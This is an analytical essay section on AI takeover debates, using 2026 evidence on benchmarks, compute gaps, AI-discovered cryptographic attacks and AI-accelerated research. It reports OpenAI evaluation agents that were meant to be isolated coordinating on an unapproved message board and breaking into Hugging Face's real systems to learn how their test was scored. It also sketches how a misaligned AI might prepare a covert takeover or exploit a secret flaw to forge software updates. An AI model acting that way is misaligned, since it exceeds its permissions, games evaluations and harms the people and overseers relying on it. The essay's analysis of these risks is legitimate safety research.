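Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that the best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 was 0.51% in March and had reached only 7.78% by July. On September 3, ARC Prize reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on an adapted setup that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next and condensed long histories.

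Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100% on the adapted setup (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's November post *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on the standard setup, at 79% (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*).

People who expect a sharp left turn can find support in these results. The best score on games that were meant to be new to the models rose from under 8% to over 60% in less than two months. Most of the remaining failures disappeared once the model could retain its reasoning. Soares's critics could have called this jump implausible in 2022, and a company that tested only the standard setup would have badly underestimated its model.

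But within eleven weeks, Anthropic's model passed GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard setup. Even before GPT-6 Astra came out, Zeng and colleagues had found a way to get similar results from older models. Their software, Schema, has a model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use it to plan. On a public set of games, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% by itself and 95.35% with Schema. Two of Anthropic's models together reached 99%. Nobody had retrained any of these models. Much the same weakness had held back models from rival companies, and an outside team could fix it in both companies' models.

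By December, much cheaper systems had a similar ability. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of an ARC-AGI-3 competition. It used an open-source model and ran for nine hours on a single graphics card with no internet connection. The competition's games differed from those used to test the leading models, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

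Frieder attributed the result to many complementary choices in design and training, including ways of fitting a large model onto a small machine. The system also ran on software from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This is the kind of progress Hanson expected, in which many details matter and developers borrow from one another. Schema fits Yudkowsky's view better, because a single change in method produced most of the gain.

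The competition also made copying unusually easy. Entrants worked on a public test, and the winning solutions are all open source, according to Faisal. An AI that made a comparable leap in designing weapons would not publish its method, and its rivals might not know which skill to test for. The games are therefore good evidence that competitors can match a leap they have heard about, but weaker evidence that they can match a hidden one.

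### How far ahead the leaders are

On broader tests, the top models are close together and the gaps below them are larger. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, combines many tests into its Intelligence Index. *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, a page on its site, gives that model a score of 65, and the index ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second in mid-November. *Meta's Muse Ember is the cheapest model scoring 36* reports a score of 44 for Meta's Muse Wonder and 36 for its low-cost Muse Ember. The score of 44 does not cover a stronger version of Muse Wonder that Meta also has.

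Nobody knows how many points on the index would make one AI able to overpower another. The index measures how well models do tasks, most of which have no opponent. This limits what either side can conclude from the current scores and prices. Critics can point out that two companies are competing for first place and that others sell useful models for far less, and someone worried about a takeover can answer that Meta, one of the world's richest companies, is 21 points behind.

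Computing power is harder to copy than a method. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, Epoch AI compared one of China's largest AI data centers with the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It estimated that the Chinese site had about 7% of the American site's capacity. If both ran the same AI, then

copies at the American site ÷ copies at the Chinese site = 1 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 14

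A Chinese project that matched an American leap in ability could therefore still have a much smaller workforce. This supports the argument that one AI could dominate, especially if extra chips also make it think better, as they do for Sable. But the estimate compares two sites, and a country can use several at once. SpaceX also owns the largest site, while Anthropic made the top-ranked model, so the company with the most chips doesn't necessarily have the best AI, though companies can rent chips.

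Public scores also can't show how far ahead the leaders are. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who pointed out that AI companies have stronger models than the ones they release. He added that they use their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as the public does.

Suppose one company finishes a model in January and releases it in July, and a rival releases an equally good one in September. The first company appears to be two months ahead. It was actually eight months ahead if the rival released its model as soon as it was finished, but two months behind if the rival had kept its model private for ten months.

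A misaligned AI could begin preparing a takeover inside its company before outsiders knew it existed. But rivals could also have hidden models, which would make its lead shorter than it looks. This secrecy makes everyone's estimates less certain without favoring either side of the dispute.

### What a mathematical discovery is worth

Cryptography is a good test of how much power a single insight can bring, because one discovery can break a system that protects millions of computers.

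*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published by Anthropic on July 28, 2026, describes an attack on HAWK, a method for digital signatures. These signatures let a computer check that a message or software update comes from its supposed author. HAWK was a candidate to become a US standard, and experts had spent two years looking for flaws in it. Working with one researcher, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding the attack took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

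Halving a key's strength reduces the work of breaking it by far more than half. If an attacker previously needed 2^128 steps, then

2^128 → 2^64 ≈ 18 billion billion

An attacker with enough computers can sometimes manage the second number, while the first is far out of reach.

This is close to the exception Grace allowed, in which an AI solves a problem that no number of slightly less able people can solve. It also shows that an AI can find such an insight in days. But HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's article *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the flaw exposed no systems, and publishing it removed most of the power it might later have given an attacker.

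Anthropic's next results concerned lattice cryptography more generally. This kind of cryptography relies on certain problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions, which are supposed to be hard even for quantum computers. On November 30 Anthropic published four papers of results that an internal Claude model had found, with software-checked proofs. One describes a new attack. The other three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems, as The Record reported in *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

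The attack is a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattice problems. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so enlarging the problem slows it much less than it would slow an exponential attack. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* that the attack does not break the US standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organizations to keep moving to cryptography that resists quantum computers. On December 3 the US standards agency, NIST, said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

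An AI that wanted to exploit the attack would still have to obtain a powerful quantum computer, find a target that used a vulnerable system, and probably improve the attack. Yudkowsky's side can reply that an AI needs only one discovery that can be used with existing means, and that defenders were lucky in which weaknesses turned up. The three supportive papers help the other side, because the same ability can be used to find weaknesses and to show that a system is safe.

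If the finder had kept the flaw secret, HAWK's designers would have had no reason to withdraw it. NIST might eventually have approved it, and companies might have installed it in many products. The finder could then have forged signatures and perhaps passed off harmful software as a routine update. That would have given the finder real power, but only after years of waiting for others to adopt HAWK.

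The finder would also have to hope that nobody else noticed. Suppose each competitor with a similarly capable model has a 5% chance per month of finding the same flaw, independently of the others. Then

chance that the secret lasts = 0.95^(competitors × months)

The secret has a 54% chance of lasting a year with one competitor and about a 0.2% chance with ten. The real chance could be much higher, because competitors would have to look in the right place and tell somebody if they succeeded. Still, a leader cannot count on keeping a discovery that costs $100,000 secret once others have a comparable model.

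A secret flaw in cryptography already in use would be more valuable, because the finder could exploit it immediately. In *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, The Record reported in December 2026 that unpublished discoveries about cryptography now in use had led US officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods. The officials saw no immediate and widespread threat. Britain's cybersecurity agency said these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's lattice results.

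### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents that OpenAI was running broke into the real systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's investigation, published in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on a message board nobody had approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

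OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In October, it wrote in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* that it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

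The incident supports two assumptions Karnofsky made in 2022: that many copies of an AI can work together without permission, and that they can get into other people's computers. It also counts against the idea that an AI needs a grand plan to be dangerous, since wanting to know how a test was scored was apparently enough.

Critics can reply that a break-in is much less than a takeover. People discovered it, investigated it within weeks and took legal action within months, all of which a covert takeover would have to avoid. About 500 of the agents on the message board also did not join the attack, so even very similar agents may not all act together the way Sable's copies do. But these agents weren't trying to gain lasting power or, as far as METR could tell, to defeat the human response. Their exposure is therefore weak evidence of how an AI that was trying to do both would fare.

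### AI that speeds up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) makes it much harder to leave self-improvement out of the argument. Over about 11 weeks, a small METR team examined Anthropic's data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

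METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the speed-up to help from AI, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 2, the simplest reading is

pace without AI's help = 1 + 20% × (2 − 1) = 1.2

So Anthropic would have sped up only a little by itself. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck to a further speed-up over the next year.

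The estimate is uncertain. Lorica notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Well-specified tasks also have clear answers, unlike much of the work of research or of seizing power. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. Measurement may become harder still, judging by the later update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title ends "and are getting harder to measure".

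Other evidence points the same way as METR's estimate. Anthropic's staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of research, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents alone had probably more than doubled the output of a researcher at Anthropic. Kwa assumed that the new code was as good as the old, and others at METR disagreed with the conclusion. Greenblatt, who took automated research seriously, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz.

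Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates progress, and it applies whether the company observes the acceleration or expects it. On November 10 Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met this threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not what it had observed from current ones. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who now works at METR, thought the threshold had been crossed.

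Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can take all this as early confirmation, while a skeptic can answer that a doubling of speed, with people still in charge of the research, is well short of one. Both can be right about 2026, because a loop that ends in an explosion would look much the same at this stage as one that slows to a stop.

The assessment also bears on exclusivity. Kokotajlo's argument for a lasting lead failed partly because followers speed up along with the leader. If much of a company's progress comes from its own unreleased models, followers can't fully share in it. Suppose one company gains 2 units of ability a month and its rival gains 1.4. After a year the gap has grown by

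12 × (2 − 1.4) = 7.2 units

which the rival would need about five months to make up at its own pace. Anthropic seems to think secrecy matters here. It told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information that could accelerate other developers. Self-improvement may therefore create the long lead that a leap on a public test did not.

### Which comes first

The meaning of recursive self-improvement has also become less clear now that part of it is happening. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026), an AI researcher and game theorist, asks whether the term applies if people still have to do some steps while AI makes the whole process much faster. Conitzer thinks this "already seems true today". A stricter definition would require AI to do everything except obtain hardware and get people's approval. Conitzer warns that this approval could become meaningless, because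 people might approve changes they no longer understood.

As an ordinary user, Conitzer asked an AI to train a language model from scratch, and it did so without further help. When he asked for improvements, the AI tried many and apparently made some progress. The new model was far weaker than the AI that built it, partly because the AI had little computing power. This suggests that the companies with the most chips will be the first to complete the loop of recursive self-improvement.

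They have strong reasons to try. Conitzer models the decision as a game between two players. Each gains 1 from running the loop, and every loop causes expected damage r to both of them:

| | Other player runs the loop | Other player doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| You run it | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| You don't | −r | 0 |

If r is 3/4, each player does better by running the loop whatever the other does, so both end up with −1/2 when they could have had 0. If r is above 1, neither should start. But if one loop is as dangerous as two, a player who is sure the other will go ahead may as well join in, even when r is above 1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded from the company's original filing that closing this loop was its core business plan and that it expected to lose to its rivals otherwise. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had urged the industry to slow down (Chan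 and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

Under the looser definition, self-improvement has already started, so a takeover "without self-improvement" can have only one of its three meanings, that the takeover doesn't require self-improvement. Earlier AIs will probably have helped to build any AI that could take over, so the useful question is whether such an AI will arrive before AI can run the whole self-improvement loop without people.

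There is a good case that recursive self-improvement will come before an AI could take over without it. AI research happens mostly on computers, its results are often easy to check, and companies willingly supply the chips. An AI trying to take over has to work in secret and against opposition, and it needs physical resources that nobody will readily give it. But the last steps of research may depend on judgment that well-specified tasks don't measure, while a takeover might need only one good opportunity.

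In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, the writer Benjamin Todd extended the trend in Anthropic's internal data. He found that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, and that research could plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. Trends like this often don't continue. If this one does, an AI would have about a year to become capable of taking over and to do it before the self-improvement loop closed, which is less time than most routes to power seem to take.
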